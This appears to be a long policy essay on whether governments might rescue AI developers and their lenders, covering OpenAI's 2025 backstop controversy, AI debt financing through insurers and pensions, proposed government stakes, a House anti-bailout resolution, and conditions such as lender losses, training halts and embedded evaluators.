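If the state owns computing capacity, taxpayers bear the loss if demand falls short but also receive the gain if it doesn't. Private lenders get no protection unless the state also supports private projects. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) had suggested something closer to such support in June. Under its "American AI Leadership Reserve", long-term contracts would secure access to computing power and so reassure investors in private infrastructure.

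The effect of such a contract depends on its terms. If the state promised to pay at least 80 for the example project's output, whatever it was worth, the lenders would be safe and the owners would prefer the risky plan, just as with a guarantee. If the state bought a fixed amount at a fixed price, the state would profit whenever computing became more valuable, so the owners would have less to gain from the risky plan.

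Guarantees for AI companies' chip purchases are the OpenAI proposal closest to the financing example. If a federal guarantee cut interest rates by two to three percentage points, roughly the reduction CoreWeave gets from having a very strong customer, it would save borrowers $2–3 billion a year on $100 billion of debt.

### Answers from Washington

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded on 6 November that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". According to Duffy's *Why OpenAI went into crisis PR mode Thursday*, Sacks wrote that if one company failed, others would take its place. He offered easier permits and more power generation instead. The next day, unnamed officials said the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

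On 18 November, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to ask what assistance they planned to give AI companies (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked whether they would use the chip tax credit or the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government finance and direct industrial production. She also asked whom they had met and whether anyone had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop".

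Warren overstated OpenAI's request when she wrote that the company had asked for loan guarantees or grants under that Act that could prop up its data centre investments. In the October letter, Lehane had requested them for manufacturers further up the supply chain.

On 28 January 2026 Warren (2026) wrote to Altman, noting that Sacks had not replied. She asked for OpenAI's revenue forecasts to 2032, its spending commitments for the next year, and its plan if its models stopped improving. On the backstop, she asked how much federal guarantees would reduce the cost of OpenAI's debt, what the company had discussed with officials, whether it stood by the October letter, and whether it would share any gains from public support with taxpayers. None of the questions in either letter concerned the request for liability protections.

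Warren calculated that OpenAI's commitments could exceed its revenue by up to $300 billion. She counted $100 billion of revenue in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years, and subtracted the total from the $1.4 trillion in commitments. The estimate is rough. Warren left out 2026 and 2027, for which OpenAI forecast a combined $90 billion, and assumed no growth after 2030, which would tend to overstate the gap. But OpenAI must also pay its staff and other costs from the same revenue, which would widen it. Her figures for the recent past, including a loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, are more reliable.

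Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, was more open to public support. In Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025), he compares AI data centres with the transcontinental railroad. From 1862 the government gave railroad companies land along their routes and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The companies then issued private bonds secured on the same assets. The government got low rates for its own freight, but farmers in towns served by only one line might pay twice as much per unit of weight as shippers on longer routes where railroads competed. In 1887 Congress created a regulator to stop such discrimination.

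Wheeler concludes that the public should get open access to AI infrastructure, on fair terms, in return for carrying some of the risk. This would protect customers from a subsidised company that succeeds and then exploits them. It would do little about moral hazard, since a developer could offer everyone fair prices and still borrow recklessly. The detail about the bonds is more relevant to moral hazard, because there borrowers used public support to take on more private debt. Friar expected a guarantee to allow the same thing.

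### Did anyone expect a rescue?

Friar's remark suggests that in November 2025 lenders did not yet assume federal support. If they had, a formal guarantee would barely have reduced OpenAI's borrowing costs, and she would have had no reason to want one. The same reasoning applies to the bank bonds that the FDIC guaranteed in 2008.

The denials are less informative because officials lose nothing by refusing a rescue that nobody needs yet. The securities of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac carried a printed denial of government backing for years before the government rescued both companies. Sacks did give a reason to believe him when he said that competitors could replace a failed company. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, likewise argues that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Both arguments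 are convincing if one developer makes a mistake, but weaker if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because the competitors would then be in trouble too. Sacks himself later warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession.

Bond prices would be better evidence of what lenders believed. Researchers could compare the borrowing costs of OpenAI's suppliers before and after that week, as Acharya and his co-authors did for banks around the failure of Lehman Brothers. The result would be hard to interpret, because a rise after the denials could mean that investors had been counting on a rescue, or only that Friar had just reminded them that OpenAI might struggle to pay.

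The episode also does not show that hope of a rescue led OpenAI to take more risk. Altman said the company made its deals because it was short of computing power, and a company with that shortage would sign contracts with every supplier it could find, even if it expected no rescue. Warren suspects that OpenAI may be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials have no choice but to help. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, similarly told Quartz that Altman was making deals with so many partners that they would not want OpenAI to fail.

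Altman's motive matters less for the government's dilemma than for judging him. According to Warren's January letter, OpenAI's partners and others had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for the company. If OpenAI stopped paying, their lenders would ask the government for help whatever Altman had intended.

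## 2026: is the AI industry already treated as too big to fail?

The White House ruled out a federal bailout in November 2025. Such a promise becomes harder to believe as more lenders, suppliers and savers come to depend on the companies, and the AI industry borrowed far more in 2026 than before. In June 2026, Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the largest technology companies, told the Senate Banking Committee that a bailout was "arguably already underway" (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*).

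### Spending and borrowing

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71% more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the whole year. That equals roughly 2% of American economic output, though some of the money goes abroad.

Until 2024 the largest technology companies paid for most of their investment with cash from their existing businesses. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, finds in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that their spending is now on course to exceed that cash. Five of them sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026.

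Hepp counts about $520 billion of these companies' bonds, $250 billion of loans for particular data centres, $60 billion of securities backed by infrastructure and $35 billion of loans secured on chips and similar assets. He adds roughly $200 billion of private credit (loans that investment funds and insurers make directly to companies), which is his own estimate because nobody publishes a total. The sum is almost $1.1 trillion, excluding about $675 billion of leases that the five companies have signed but that have not yet begun.

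Some of the debt does not appear in the technology companies' own accounts. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, explains how this "shadow borrowing" works. Investors set up a separate company, which borrows money to build a data centre. The technology company usually owns only a minority stake in this company but signs a long lease on the data centre, and the rent repays the lenders. The technology company may also guarantee some of the payments.

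### Companies that depend on one another

Many of the largest deals involve the same few companies. Myers West lists these for OpenAI, with the terms announced in 2025.

| Partner | What OpenAI agreed to buy | Ownership link |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion of computing power | – |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of computing power | Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI |
| Amazon | $38 billion of computing power | – |
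| CoreWeave | $22 billion of computing power | – |
| Nvidia | Systems for 10 gigawatts of data centres | Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI |
| AMD | Chips worth billions of dollars | OpenAI can acquire 10% of AMD |

If its revenue falls short, OpenAI may break its contracts with several of these companies at once. Microsoft would then lose a customer, and its stake in OpenAI would lose value.

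A June 2026 deal for Anthropic passes the risk through more companies. According to Hepp, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a company to raise $35 billion of debt, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If the rent stops, the company sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any debt the sale doesn't repay. But Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips, so it is least able to keep that promise when the whole industry is in trouble.

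### What a slump could do to the economy

Less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, David Sacks cited a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that AI-related investment accounted for half of American economic growth, and wrote that a reversal "would risk recession". The estimate is probably too high if it ignores imports, because a chip made in Taiwan adds nothing to American output. But a reversal could also harm the economy in ways other than reducing investment.

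About 60% of Americans own shares, and seven technology companies make up about a third of the market. Myers West cites research suggesting that a $1 trillion fall in share prices would cut consumer spending by about $35 billion. In Hepp's severe scenario, which he does not offer as a forecast, AI-linked shares lose $10–14 trillion. If spending fell in proportion, it would drop by $350–490 billion, or more than 1% of annual output, which could plausibly tip the economy into recession.

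This is a good reason to expect the government to act in a slump, but it could help without rescuing AI companies. Lower interest rates and higher unemployment benefits would support spending even if a developer's lenders took heavy losses.

AI shares fell sharply in July 2026. Dayen (2026) reports in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund worth $45 billion at its height, lost 67% that month. It sold nearly all its shares to Citadel Securities, a private trading firm. The fund's own investors bore the loss, as they would in any other industry.

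Myers West claims that a bailout has already begun, citing public support for the industry such as federal land for data centres and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island that will supply Microsoft. AI Now Institute's *You May Already Be Bailing Out the AI Business* adds that regulatory changes would protect the companies if private investors pulled back. Most of this is better described as a subsidy. Cheap land encourages a company to build more, but it doesn't repay the company's lenders if the project fails. The government could lose money on the reactor loan, but the borrower is the power company Constellation.

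### From a data centre loan to a state tax bill

Dayen, a journalist at *The American Prospect*, argues that a bailout could happen without any new decision in Washington. He draws on *Private Credit's State Backstop* (Granato and Drall, 2026), a legal study of life insurers. Life insurers collect premiums years or decades before they pay claims, so they are well suited to financing long projects. Since 2008, private equity firms, which buy whole companies with their investors' money, have bought several large life insurers and put more of the insurers' assets into private credit.

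Suppose such an insurer has $100 billion of assets and owes its policyholders $96 billion, leaving a cushion of $4 billion. It holds $15 billion of private credit, of which $5 billion finances AI data centres. An AI developer stops paying rent, and the data centre loans lose 40% of their value, or $2 billion. The slump also reduces the value of the other $10 billion of private credit by 20%, or another $2 billion, which uses up the cushion. Any further loss leaves the insurer unable to pay its policyholders in full.

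When a life insurer becomes insolvent, the state's regulator takes control of it outside the ordinary bankruptcy process, and a guaranty association protects policyholders up to a limit, often about $300,000 each. The association raises this money only after the failure, by charging other insurers in the same state and line of business, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

In about 40 states, those insurers can then subtract the charge from the taxes they owe on premiums, usually over five to ten years. For a $1 billion charge paid at once, the tax savings are worth about $870 million if spread over five years and $770 million over ten, at an interest rate of 5%. State taxpayers therefore bear most of the cost. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Granato contrasts this with 2008, when Congress had to vote on the bank bailout. State legislators approved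 the tax credit long ago, so they don't need to vote again when an insurer fails.

The arrangement also creates moral hazard. Policyholders below the limit have little reason to ask how their insurer invests. The charges depend on each surviving insurer's premiums, not on the risks it took, so careful insurers pay for reckless ones. A private equity firm that owns both an insurer and a credit fund may also be tempted to move the fund's worst loans to the insurer. Drall cites research finding that insurers pay 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points more for an asset when they buy it from an affiliate.

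### How large the insurance route could be

Researchers at the Chicago Fed estimated that life insurers held $849 billion of private credit in 2024, according to Axios' *The overlooked private credit risk is in life insurance* (2026). PYMNTS's *Insurance Sector’s Private Credit Ties Has Investors Concerned* cites a Barclays analysis that found private credit made up about 10% of the industry's assets by the end of 2025, and perhaps more than 15% at insurers tied to private equity. The blog post *Socialising financial exposure* (2026) quotes Dayen as saying that private equity firms own at least $1.5 trillion in life insurance assets.

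Only some of this money finances AI. Hepp expects total credit losses of $60–140 billion in his severe scenario, shared among insurers, pension funds and endowments. Drall, citing unfinished research, says insurers could survive moderate losses on private credit but losses of 15–20% might wipe out their capital. AI loans alone would probably not bankrupt a well-diversified insurer. The danger is greater if an insurer has concentrated on AI loans or if an AI slump also hurts other borrowers.

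*Private Credit and Life Insurer Solvency* (2026), by the credit rating agency KBRA, rejects the idea of a taxpayer backstop. It points out that other insurers fund the guaranty system and that holding private credit doesn't make an insurer insolvent. KBRA is right that nobody has yet shown such an insolvency to be likely. But when it argues that the money does not come "through taxpayer appropriations", it overlooks the tax credit, which costs a state as much as spending the same sum.

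The International Center for Law & Economics found that insurers with more private credit generally looked financially stronger. It thinks this probably reflects differences between the insurers, so the finding doesn't show that private credit is safe. Lucas (2026) reports in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* that in June 2026 regulators were examining whether the credit ratings on data centre debt were reliable.

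Losses on AI investments could also reach governments through public pensions. Myers West notes that pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have invested in a fund that helped finance a Meta data centre in Louisiana. If a public pension fund loses money, state and local governments usually have to contribute more.

Neither route rescues an AI developer. Guaranty associations pay policyholders, and the developer's shareholders get nothing. But if protected savings make insurers more willing to lend, developers and their suppliers can borrow more cheaply and build more. That raises financial risk but gives a developer no direct reason to spend less on safety.

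### Why the government might let a developer fail

An AI developer has no depositors who could start a run, and many lenders to its suppliers have made multi-year commitments. Hepp therefore expects losses to emerge gradually, through delayed projects and renegotiated loans. That would give officials time to arrange a bankruptcy, as they did with General Motors.

Albergotti argued in 2025 that competitors could replace a failed technology company. Customers of one model can often switch to another, and the failed company's chips would still work. Hepp cites the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which became essential even though many of the companies that first built them failed financially. An orderly sale could preserve most of what the public needs.

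This argument is weaker if a customer has built its systems around one model, or if rivals have no spare computing power. In an industry-wide slump, many companies would be trying to sell chips to few buyers, though low demand would also leave plenty of computing power for the remaining customers.

Some AI developers can also draw on profits from other businesses. Google can cover its AI losses with money from advertising, and Microsoft with money from software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company that must cover their debts, although their investors might choose to. The large companies also have less spare cash to absorb losses now that their spending is catching up with the cash they earn.

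Rescuing a developer whose operations lose money every year also poses a practical problem. A single payment can cover a bank's bad mortgages, but this developer would need more public money every year until its revenue exceeded its costs. A government could reasonably choose instead to support the customers while they moved to another supplier.

### The national security argument

A government might still save a developer whose collapse would do little financial damage, because it needs the technology for defence or does not want a rival country to acquire it. Congress cited national security in 2020 when it set up a fund that many people thought was meant for Boeing.

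Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told CNBC that the only way for AI developers to deal with their liabilities was to tell the government "nationalise us, please". In *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) agrees and extends the argument to the debt that financed the developers' data centres. He expects Washington to end up bearing that risk too.

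The state could protect a technology without protecting everyone who lent money to develop it. It could buy the model weights, hire key staff, block a sale to a foreign buyer, or finance the company through bankruptcy while creditors took losses. These options would take time to arrange, and staff might leave in the meantime, so officials in a hurry might pay the company's bills instead. Lenders who expect such a bailout will charge less for risk, but the prospect of nationalisation would reassure them less, because they can't know which debts the state would take over.

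National security could also raise safety risk. A developer has less to fear from breaking safety rules if it believes the government needs its models too much to shut them down.

### Talks on government stakes

On 5 June 2026 President Trump said that the government might take shares in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Under one idea, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Trump argued the public would like AI better if it shared in the industry's success.

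By early July, Sam Altman was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its shares to public funds, according to a *Financial Times* report described in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not joined in. These reports describe proposals and talks, but no completed deal.

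A 5% stake would give the government only a small financial reason to rescue a company. Suppose a rescue costs $50 billion and leaves the company's existing shares worth $200 billion. The government's stake would then be worth $10 billion, so the net cost would be $40 billion. The government could recover far more by letting existing shareholders lose everything and taking new shares in return for its money, much as it took 79.9% of AIG.

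Owning shares in every leading developer would also reduce the government's need to save any one of them, because its other stakes would gain value if a failed company's customers moved to rivals. This would not protect the government if the whole industry declined.

The political effect may be larger than the financial one. If millions of voters expect payments from a public fund, they have a reason to want share prices supported. Companies that gave up a 5% stake in good times could argue that the public, having shared their gains, should now share their losses. Lenders might also see the stake as a sign of official backing, as they did with Fannie Mae's charter and small line of credit at the Treasury. A stake probably makes a rescue somewhat more likely, even if the contract doesn't provide for one.

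A government stake would also create a conflict of interest in safety regulation. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this concern. A government that owned part of a developer would lose money by forcing it to withdraw a profitable but dangerous model. Five per cent of one company is small beside the federal budget, but the officials managing the stake might still press regulators to be lenient.

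### The House resolution against a bailout

On 28 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters announced a resolution that is the clearest promise so far not to rescue the industry, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). They introduced it in the House the next day with 11 other Democrats (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026).

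*Expressing the sense of the House of Representatives that Congress must refuse* (Casar, 2026), a draft resolution, opposes emergency Federal Reserve loans, Treasury capital and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies. It also opposes such support for financial companies that get into trouble by lending to them. Under the resolution, failed AI companies should go through bankruptcy, and executives who broke the law or took excessive risks should return their gains, including any "survival bunkers". The resolution promises help for workers, savers and poorer households instead.

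Manríquez (2026) explains in *'Let Them Fail'* that the Fed and the Treasury can use some of the listed powers without a new vote in Congress. The resolution is not a law and would not take those powers away, even if the House passed it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Casar wants the next House to vote on a new version.

The resolution became more important on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Waters is now in line to chair the House committee that oversees banks. A lender counting on Congress to approve a large rescue has reason to take her opposition seriously, because a committee chair can delay a bill or demand harsher terms. The sponsors would also be embarrassed to reverse their position within a few months.

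But the text leaves room for several kinds of support. It opposes rescuing insolvent companies, but in a panic officials can often claim that a company is solvent and only short of cash. It does not clearly rule out broad support for the bond market like the Fed's programme of 2020, which could help AI companies along with everyone else. It also cannot stop state guaranty associations from paying life insurance claims.

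The promise to protect savers creates another problem. Pension funds and insurers are among the industry's lenders, and the resolution calls for bankruptcy courts to give priority to pension and retirement fund holders. This aim is humane, but managers of private credit funds that raise much of their money from pensions may hope for government protection too.

A nonbinding resolution can slightly lower lenders' expectations of a rescue, mostly by showing who would oppose one. But a government may still prefer to pay for a rescue once a crisis has begun. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare before a crisis, because in 2008 they were unprepared and approved one rescue after another. Preparation would make a promise not to rescue AI companies more believable than another statement of opposition would.

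### How an implicit guarantee would show up

If lenders expected a rescue, they would charge AI companies less than their risk of failure justifies. Suppose a company has a yearly chance *p* of defaulting, lenders would lose a share *L* of their money if it did, and they see a chance *g* that the state would cover the loss. Ignoring any extra reward for bearing risk, they would charge a spread of

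*s* = *pL*(1 − *g*).

If lenders expect a 4% chance of default, a 60% loss in a default, and no chance of rescue, they would charge a spread of 2.4 percentage points. If they see a one in four chance of rescue, the spread falls to 1.8 points. But they would also charge 1.8 points if they expected no rescue and put the chance of default at 3%. A low interest rate alone therefore doesn't show whether lenders expect a government rescue or think the company is unlikely to default.

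Researchers need a separate measure of the company's own strength, such as a stand-alone credit rating, which leaves out the expected state support that rating agencies add for many banks. In September 2026 bankers were pressing for OpenAI and Anthropic to win investment-grade ratings, according to Rao (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*. If an agency raised a developer's rating because it expected government support, that would be direct evidence that the agency believed there was an implicit guarantee. A high rating could also come from fast-growing revenue.

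Researchers could also compare share prices with credit default swaps, as the IMF did for banks. The method only works for companies with publicly traded shares, so Oracle and CoreWeave would be easier to study than a private developer. Myers West says that more investors are buying these swaps to protect themselves against AI losses. That suggests they don't trust the state to pay, though some buyers may be speculating on a failure.

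A third test would be to look at how prices moved after official statements. If lenders had been hoping for a rescue, then compared with similar companies in other industries, AI companies' borrowing costs should have risen after Casar's resolution and the Democratic victory, and fallen after Trump's remarks about government stakes. Such comparisons would be difficult because an election also changes expectations about taxes and regulation. The test would also miss much of the debt that matters, because private loans trade too rarely to show a reaction within days.

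No one appears to have published any of these measurements for AI developers or their main suppliers by early December 2026. The terms of Anthropic's chip lease are weak evidence that lenders were not confident of a government rescue. Broadcom's promise to cover losses allowed the best-protected lenders to charge interest rates close to those Broadcom pays. If they had already been confident that the government would cover Anthropic's debts, the chipmaker's guarantee would have been worth much less to them.

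## Which conditions on emergency support could limit reckless risk-taking

If lenders don't yet count on a rescue of the AI industry, the government still has time to decide what a rescue would cost AI companies and their lenders. The terms can discourage risk-taking only if companies and lenders know them in advance and believe the government will enforce them.

We can compare such terms using the financing example from the start of this history. The owners put in 20 and borrow 80. The safe plan pays 110, and the risky plan pays 160 or 40 with equal odds. If the state guarantees the whole loan and asks for nothing in return, the owners expect 40 from the risky plan and 30 from the safe one.

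### Fees and penalty rates

If the state charges a flat fee of 15 in advance, the owners now expect 25 from the risky plan and 15 from the safe one. The gap is still 10, because they pay the same fee under either plan. Owners who have to put in 20 won't build the safe project, because they expect only 15 back, but they still expect a profit of 5 from the risky one. A flat fee can therefore drive careful companies away and leave the state guaranteeing the reckless ones.

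A fee of 20 on the risky plan alone leaves it worth 20, less than the safer plan's 30. To charge that fee, officials need to know which plan a company is following and how likely that plan is to fail. They could charge the old nuclear indemnity fee without knowing either, but only because it didn't depend on how safely a reactor was run.

A penalty rate on an emergency loan after a failure has no effect on owners who have already lost everything. If the risky plan fails, the project is worth 40 and the company owes 80, so the owners lose their whole stake whether the state charges 12% or 50%. Taking their shares costs them nothing either, because the shares are worthless.

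A penalty matters more if the same owners can expect profits after a rescue. Suppose those later profits are worth 60 today. If the state gives the company the missing 40, the owners expect 100 from the risky plan and 90 from the safe one. If the state lends the 40 and is repaid, they expect 80 from the risky plan. Interest of 12% for one year lowers that only to 77.6, so having to repay the loan discourages the risky plan much more than the penalty rate does.

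### Losses for lenders

After the bad outcome, the lenders are 40 short. If the state covers only 20 of that, they demand 100 after a good outcome, the same as when they saw a one in two chance of a full rescue. The owners then expect 30 from either plan. If the state covers less than 20, the safe plan is better for the owners.

| Terms of support | Owners expect, safe plan | Owners expect, risky plan |
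|---|---|---|
| Full guarantee, no charge | 30 | 40 |
| Full guarantee, flat fee of 15 | 15 | 25 |
| Full guarantee, fee of 20 on the risky plan only | 30 | 20 |
| Full guarantee, penalty on owners with nothing left | 30 | 40 |
| State covers 20 of the lenders' loss | 30 | 30 |
| State covers 10 of the lenders' loss | 30 | 25 |

Only losses for lenders and a fee based on the company's behaviour remove the owners' reason to gamble. Lender losses are easier for officials to administer than the fee, because lenders with their own money at risk judge the company's plans themselves.

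Lenders must also believe that they will bear losses. Suppose the state announces that it will cover 10, but lenders see a 50% chance that it will give in and cover all 40. They expect 25 on average and demand 95 after a good outcome. The owners expect 32.5 from the risky plan, so they choose it. During the AIG rescue, officials asked banks to accept less than they were owed, but the banks made no concessions. A government would do better to write the loss into law or into the loan contracts before anyone lends, an arrangement that bank regulators call a bail-in.

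Lenders who face a bail-in will charge more from the start, and some worthwhile data centres won't be built as a result. If insurers and pension funds hold much of the debt, their losses could also create new pressure for a rescue. Officials would need to know who holds the debt before promising to let those holders lose money.

### The AI Now Institute's terms for public money

The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) opposes any bailout of AI companies. It calls on Congress to state plainly that there will be no rescue, repeal tax breaks for data centres, and take control of any loans or guarantees the White House offers the companies. If federal support continues, the institute wants strict conditions on it.

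Companies that broke the conditions would automatically have to return money in proportion to the breach. Officials would check compliance using independent records, such as audited utility bills, rather than a company's own statements. Repeated breaches would end the support and bar the company from future help.

Independent checking is valuable, but recovering money later has the same weakness as a penalty rate. In the financing example, the state could collect a penalty for choosing the risky plan only if the outcome was good, and it would then have to take more than 20 from the owners to make the safe plan more attractive to them.

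The AI Now Institute would also ban share buybacks. Such a ban can reduce risk if it starts early, because the owners can still lose money that stays in the company. The institute wants the ban to cover all of a recipient's funds. The CHIPS Act of 2022 only stopped chip companies from spending their federal grants on buybacks, so they could still buy back shares with other money.

Another condition would cap pay, including shares, at $5 million for executives of any company that builds, finances or operates a federally supported data centre. Some companies would probably refuse public money to avoid the cap, as some banks did in 2008. That would reduce the state's exposure, although it might also keep out the strongest companies.

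AI Now's disclosure rules may do more to limit reckless borrowing. Each project would have to name its lenders, ultimate owner and any shell companies involved. Limits on support would apply to the whole corporate group, so a technology company could not avoid them by borrowing through a separate company.

Most of the remaining conditions concern electricity, water, jobs and local taxes. None requires a developer to test its models, so a company could meet every condition and still neglect safety.

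### Conditions aimed at safety

A government that rescued a developer could require it to stop dangerous work, admit outside evaluators, secure its model weights or replace its leaders. In a crisis, compliance with some of these conditions would be much easier to check than compliance with others.

| Condition | Can officials check it in a crisis? | What they need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to risky training or deployment | Mostly, from computing use and public access | A definition of what must stop |
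| Outside evaluators | Only if the evaluators already know the systems | Lasting access and legal authority |
| Secured model weights | Partly, because a stolen copy may already exist | Access limits and reliable records |
| New leadership | Yes | A successor whom key staff will accept |

A large training run occupies thousands of chips, so the company that runs the data centre can tell whether they are busy, but it is harder to tell what they are doing. A developer might describe a forbidden training run as routine service to customers, and officials would need technical staff to check.

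A halt to training could make a rescue cheaper. Suppose a developer has $20 billion a year in revenue and spends $14 billion serving customers and $30 billion developing new models, for an annual loss of $24 billion. If it stopped developing new models, it would have $6 billion a year left before debt payments. Customers might gradually leave for rivals with newer models, but the service could support itself for a while. A halt to deployment would eliminate the revenue and cut off the customers the rescue was meant to protect, so it makes sense only if the model itself is dangerous.

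The prospect of a halt might also deter founders who are not deterred by losing money, since a founder who cares most about winning the race may still fear having to stop. Nobody has tested this, and the same founder might hide a problem to avoid the halt.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

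The right to remove information mattered within weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers must therefore largely trust METR's judgement.

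Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in the newsletter *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

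The objection about authority is the most serious, because a bank supervisor's power comes from the law. A rescue contract could give evaluators similar power by having the state appoint and pay them, forbidding the company to dismiss them, and letting officials see evidence that the public cannot. But a team that arrived on the day of the rescue would take months to understand the developer's systems, so the state would gain much more from evaluators who were in place before the rescue.

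### Protecting the weights and replacing the leaders

A financial crisis at a developer makes theft of the model weights more likely. Employees who expect to lose their jobs may take a copy with them, and the company may stop paying the people who guard its computers. Officials can quickly restrict access, but they can't prove that nobody made a copy the week before, so the developer has to keep good records from the start.

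Officials can confirm a change of chief executive at once, and the German banking evidence gives some support for dismissals. Dismissing a chief executive may be harder at an AI developer, where much of the value lies in staff who can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within a week. A developer close to bankruptcy would have less to offer its staff, so a government might find them even harder to keep.

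### Making earlier care a condition of help

Conditions that take effect at a rescue can make a developer safer from then on, but they encourage care beforehand only if the developer expects them. A government could encourage more care beforehand by offering emergency support only to developers that had already taken certain precautions.

In the safety example, a company worth $20 billion skips a $0.5 billion precaution because it would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $0.2 billion. Suppose the company sees a 5% chance of needing emergency support for an unrelated financial reason, and the support would be worth $6 billion to its owners. If the company must take the precaution to qualify, qualifying is worth another $0.3 billion, just enough to make the precaution break even.

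The same $6 billion would also encourage the owners to borrow too much, so this approach reduces safety risk but increases financial risk. It fails if the company expects the government to rescue it even without the precaution. It also has little effect on a developer such as Google, which may never need emergency support.

### Ordinary bankruptcy

The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, would let failing AI companies go bankrupt. Under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code, a company can hold off its creditors while it restructures its debts and keeps operating. This process is too slow for a large bank because it could freeze customers' deposits for months or years, but the institute argues that Chapter 11 is good enough for a technology company.

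The institute expects AI companies to claim that they are solvent and only short of cash. It would judge solvency by what a company's assets could sell for today, without counting on a recovery. After the Bear Stearns rescue, the Federal Reserve took more than ten years to sell the bank's bad assets and earned about 1% a year on them, less than inflation. Waiting for prices to recover would be even riskier with AI chips, which lose value quickly.

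A government might want to help only companies hit by a shock they didn't cause. Open Markets objects that an outside shock may merely expose a company's weakness. It cites the airlines that the US government helped after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In the following years, nearly every major airline went bankrupt or sold itself to a rival to avoid bankruptcy.

In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht expects other companies to absorb a failed developer's chips and staff, and points out that many of the promised data centres don't exist yet. But he finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, because so many companies depend on its contracts.

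The legal process could be slow and uncertain. The law firm Spencer Fane warns in *The New Distressed Asset* that Congress and the courts have not settled important questions about an AI company's data and intellectual property. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues argue in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that such cases will need people who understand both the law and the technology. A court might have to decide whether a buyer can use a model trained on data that the developer had no right to transfer.

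Open Markets also wants regulators to stop the largest technology companies from buying failed developers cheaply. This would protect competition, but it would leave fewer buyers with the money and computing power to keep a large model running. Lenders would probably recover less, which would make them more cautious about lending but make a failure harder to manage.

### When the developer has caused an accident

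Ordinary bankruptcy works less well if the developer fails because it can't compensate everyone it has harmed. Lenders who hold the chips as collateral would normally collect from their sale before the victims did.

A law that paid victims before those lenders could reduce safety risk. Suppose the $20 billion company in the safety example also owes $30 billion to secured lenders. If victims came first, a $100 billion accident would also cost the lenders their $30 billion. The precaution makes that accident one percentage point less likely, so it would save the lenders $0.3 billion on average. If they passed the saving on through lower interest, the precaution would save the company $0.5 billion in all, exactly what it costs. The lenders would then have a reason to ask about testing, unless they expected the state to repay them after an accident.

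### Buying data centres after a crash

*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) opposes any bailout of AI companies or financial firms that lend to them. If the government did help, Ramzanali would want the public to get something comparable in return, such as shares. He also proposes that public laboratories buy failed data centres at a discount and turn them into a public cloud, which would rent out or share computing power.

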